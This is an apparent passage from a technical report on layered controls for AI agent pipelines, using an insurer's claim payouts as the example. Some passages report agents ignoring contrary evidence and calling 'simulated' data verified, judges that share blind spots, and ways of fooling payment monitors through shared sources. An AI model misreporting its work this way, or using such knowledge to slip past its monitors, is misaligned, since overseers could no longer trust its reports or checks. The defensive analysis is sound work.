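This order also puts the fastest and least expensive controls first. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested an assistant for the control room of the Greek electricity grid. Its fixed checks took about 12 milliseconds per request, compared with 1,887 for the language model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which screens agents' tool calls, sends only 3.1% of its decisions to a model judge because two layers that need less computation settle the rest. For the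 insurer, most of the saving comes from having adjusters review fewer claims. Reviewing all 10,000 would cost $500,000, while reviewing the 1,400 that the evaluator flags costs $70,000.

A cheap first stage can save money even if it doesn't pass the right cases to the expensive one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a small model that checks whether sources support a statement and passes its uncertain cases to a frontier model. The combination cost $2.92 per thousand statements, against $8.93 for the frontier model alone, with about the same accuracy. But passing on the same number of cases at random gave about the same accuracy for $2.81. The combination let through 19.2% of unsupported statements, compared with 14.1% for the frontier model, though the difference could be due to chance. An insurer should compare its own escalation rule with random selection.

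A late change can invalidate an earlier check. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, combining checks safely requires that what each check guarantees covers what the next one assumes. For example, if the adjuster raises the payout from $3,700 to $5,400, the policy check has approved only the first amount, so the program has to run the policy check again before the final query.

Checking early can also stop an error from spreading. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), four agents worked in sequence, and code compared the numbers in their outputs with reference values. Without checks, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end, compared with 58.4% with a single check after the last agent and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. The paper attributes the difference to timing, but the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier ones also passed corrections to the next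 agent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a final check would work if it could send the case back.

### When a control breaks down

A control can crash, time out or return something unreadable. A pipeline that then lets the action go ahead *fails open*, and one that blocks it *fails closed*. If the action is a payment the insurer can't recover, the pipeline should fail closed, because a missing verdict is no evidence that the payment is right.

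Agent software doesn't always do this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 runs in one public collection of failures. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An insurance pipeline with the same fault could issue a payment that nobody had proposed.

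Missing sources cause a similar problem. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) simulated 23,000 credit cases, 15.6% of which lacked an answer from a source needed for the decision. A pipeline that ignored such gaps decided 55.1% of those cases. Adding a judge and a recovery step reduced the share to 6.5%. That result doesn't measure a real control, because the simulation assumed that the judge would detect 85% of errors.

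A control that blocks every request it can't resolve can also block legitimate ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that screens agents' tool calls for hidden instructions. It sends borderline requests to a classifier and blocks any that remain unresolved. In a test with 25,000 prompts, 7,453 were borderline, and the gateway blocked all 237 legitimate requests among them. A stronger classifier correctly identified 202 legitimate requests, but the gateway's release rules still blocked them all. An insurer can make the same mistake if it adds a better evaluator without checking that a favourable verdict can lead to payment.

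Whether to wait for a broken control to be fixed depends on the harm from delay. Suppose the policy database is down for a day, and there is a 2% chance that a relevant fact has changed since the last check. Paying the $3,700 for the kitchen floor without the final query has an expected loss of $74, so the insurer should wait unless another day would harm the household by more than that. If a different family can't live in its house and needs $150 for a hotel tonight, the insurer should pay, because the expected loss is only $3 and waiting would leave the family without a place to sleep.

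Blocking an action leaves things as they are, which may or may not be safe. Blocking an agent's proposal to end a family's temporary housing keeps the family housed, but blocking a proposal to start it leaves them without a place to stay. The insurer therefore has to choose the default for each action and give every hold a deadline, after which a named adjuster decides. Without a deadline, a broken control can have the effect of a refusal even though nobody decided to refuse.

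### The combined miss rate

Suppose three controls miss 30%, 20% and 10% of bad payouts. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.30 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.006$$

or 0.6%. Of the insurer's 1,200 bad payouts, about 7 would go out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives this product as the usual argument for layered controls and adds that it needs correcting wherever independence fails.

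Now suppose that 5% of bad payouts rest on a false record that all three controls read, such as the January copy of the policy. All three miss these payouts, and they miss the rest at the same rates as before:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.006 = 0.0557$$

About 5.6% of bad payouts now get through, or 67 of the 1,200. Each control's miss rate has also risen a little, to 33.5%, 24% and 14.5%, but that isn't the main cause, because 5.2% of bad payouts would still get through if those rates had stayed at 30%, 20% and 10%.

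Adding another good control, the usual remedy, helps little if it relies on the same false record. One that misses only 10% of the ordinary cases would reduce the 67 bad payouts to 61. A live database query that catches 80% of the false-record cases and nothing else would miss 96% of all bad payouts on its own, but adding it to the same three controls instead would reduce the 67 to 19.

For two controls, the exact formula is

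$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last factor is the second control's miss rate on the cases that the first control missed. An insurer that tests its evaluator on a random sample of bad payouts doesn't measure this rate, because the earlier checks would have caught most of those payouts.

False alarms add up across controls, as they do across abstention rules, but here overlap helps by reducing the total. With false-alarm rates of 2%, 3% and 5%, the three controls would stop 9.7% of good payouts if the alarms were independent, but only 5% if they all fell on the same claims.

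### Measuring shared errors between controls

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how far real controls depart from independence. It used 1,119 labelled actions that an agent might propose, such as deleting a database, including 560 that a control should block. The five controls were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

The rules missed 13.4% of the bad actions and a Claude Opus judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A Claude Haiku judge also missed 10.5%, but both judges missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected. Pairs of judges from different developers did little better. The correlated errors that make agents' votes misleading therefore also affect model judges used as controls.

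To compare such pairs, Yang converts a combined miss rate into an equivalent number of independent controls:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where *P*<sub>joint</sub> is the share of bad cases that every control misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the controls' own miss rates. The two Claude judges count as 1.3 controls, and the rules with the Opus judge count as 2.1. By the same measure, the insurer's three controls with the false record count as about 1.9.

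Improving one control didn't always improve the combination. When Yang counted a referral to a person as a miss, an extra set of rules for cloud systems lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the extra rules caught no bad actions that any group of three judges had missed. By the same count, a crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of bad actions caught two or three of those that each group of judges had missed.

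These results don't establish that rules and judges err independently. Yang set two tests for independence in advance, and neither established it. The rules' miss rate also looks better than it should, because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three sets of actions. On the third set, the rules missed 52.9%. On 558 risky code snippets from another research team, every control missed most cases, and the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Nobody tried to evade the controls in these tests, but an attacker could look for an action that gets past both the rules and the judges.

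The result can depend more on whether a referral to a person counts as a success than on which model is used. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 bad actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if none did. If reviewers caught 80% of the 47, the rate would be 3.1%. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, it would be 8.7%.

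Repeating the same check helps even less than adding a second judge. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the check caught 75.4% of the errors after the first agent, 51.7% after the second and 10.7% after the third, but all three checks together caught only 76.9%. Independent checks with those rates would have caught 89.4%.

Like agents, controls can share errors through a common specification as well as a common record. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The insurer's policy rules, evaluator instructions and adjuster training may all come from one claims manual. If that manual wrongly says that slow leaks are covered, every control will approve claims for them. A held-out test won't reveal the mistake, because the adjusters'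 labels will contain it too.

Using separate sources may also reduce false alarms. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Zanolini's study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. For the kitchen floor, the insurer would need one confirmation from the policy database and another from the plumber, rather than two readings of the claim file.

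### What 95 failed runs contained

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also estimates which controls could have reached failures that actually happened. The estimate covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, nearly all on question-answering tasks. For each run, a Claude model read the record and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. It then looked for evidence against that error and listed the controls that could have detected the error and acted on it.

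The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 60 of those runs (88%). Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next step but kept the underlying false belief. The insurer's pipeline would have the same problem if it sent a doubtful claim back to the payout agent but left the January policy in the file.

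The sample makes recovery look rarer than it is because it includes only failed runs. If an agent noticed the evidence and fixed the error, the run may have succeeded and been left out.

| Control | Failed runs it might have reached | Nearest equivalent for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge reading the unused evidence | 74% | An evaluator that reads the whole file |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | A written record of the claim and the questions to settle |
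| Rechecking the environment | 43% | Freshness and precondition checks |
| Human review | 33% | An adjuster |
| Runtime policy | 32% | The policy check |
| Tests | 21% | Code that recalculates the payout |

These shares overlap because several controls could have reached the same run. The judge and the task contract together would have reached at least 74% of the runs and possibly all of them.

A language model made all these judgments, and the researchers report no check of them by a human annotator. They did compare where the model placed the start of the error with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs, although they don't measure quite the same thing. This comparison doesn't test the model's judgments about controls.

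No one ran the controls, either. The 74% assumes that a judge would use evidence the agents ignored, but the judge might ignore it too. Failed runs also can't show how often a control would stop good work, and a judge that rejected everything would have reached all 95. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so runtime policies and human approval might matter more in a pipeline that sends money.

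### Removing one control at a time

Researchers usually measure a control's contribution by switching it off and repeating the test, which is called an ablation. Mylonas and colleagues did this with the grid assistant. Without schema validation, 18 of 36 malformed requests went through. Without the approval step, all 45 actions that needed permission ran unapproved. Removing each control worsened the failure it was meant to prevent and left the other test results unchanged, so these controls prevented different failures.

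Two further controls overlapped. One was code that summarized the raw data before the model read it, and the other withheld answers whose numbers didn't follow a required link to a source. When the second control withheld an answer, the operator got a standard summary instead. Each combination went through 132 runs:

| Summaries | Output validation | Answers with unsupported numbers delivered | Tasks completed |
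|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 | 119 |
| On | Off | 1 | 120 |
| Off | On | 0 | 113 |
| Off | Off | 9 | 106 |

Removing validation alone made little difference. One more task succeeded, because validation had withheld a correct answer. But when the summaries were turned off, validation stopped nine unsupported answers. A test that removes only one control at a time would miss validation's value as a backup.

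In the main test, 11 of 310 ordinary runs gave wrong answers that passed every control. The assistant chose the wrong source, date, hour or count, for example by reporting a forecast of electricity generation instead of demand. These answers passed because the numbers came from real records.

Switching a control off can also change more than its verdict. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that removing BARBICAN's classifier changed 674 decisions if the gateway then allowed borderline requests to continue, 135 if they stayed unresolved, and 12 if the gateway used its own fallback. They then kept the classifier step but fixed its answer, first at "malicious" and then at "benign". The two versions differed on 152 requests, which is the most that any classifier in that position could affect.

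The insurer would have the same difficulty measuring the value of its adjusters. If it removed them and paid all 1,400 flagged claims, it would make 960 bad payouts. If it held those claims instead, it would make no bad payouts but would hold up 440 good ones. Contributions were measured by removing or isolating parts in 16 of the 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed, but only one evaluation fully explained what happened to the cases that the missing part would have handled.

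The result also depends on the test cases. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), which protects groups of agents, fixed checks on routing, format and permissions reduced successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%. When individual agents already had guards, adding checks on the meaning of messages reduced successful attacks from 7.8% to 5.1%. By contrast, in *NEXUS* (2026), which used synthetic data, rules and inspection of tool arguments did most of the detection. A learned risk score mainly helped the system choose the right response, raising the accuracy of that choice by 27.3 percentage points. An insurer can't tell from either result how much its own rules would catch.

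Evidence from financial decisions is thinner. Singh and Bhowmick's underwriting system decided 70% of 20 test applications correctly. It applied every hard-stop rule correctly and erred only in cases that needed more judgment. It was slower than a single prompt to a cloud model. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks the records needed to report ablations, delay, cost or savings in human review. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) proposes removing permissions, validation and confirmation one at a time, but leaves the full study for later.

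To measure the overlap without switching anything off, an insurer can run every automated control on the same labelled claims, record each result even after an earlier control has flagged the claim, and count the bad payouts that all of them miss. The random sample of 2,500 claims it needs to test its evaluator would contain about 300 bad payouts. The three controls in the example would all miss about 2 of those 300 if their misses were independent, and about 17 if they shared the false record.
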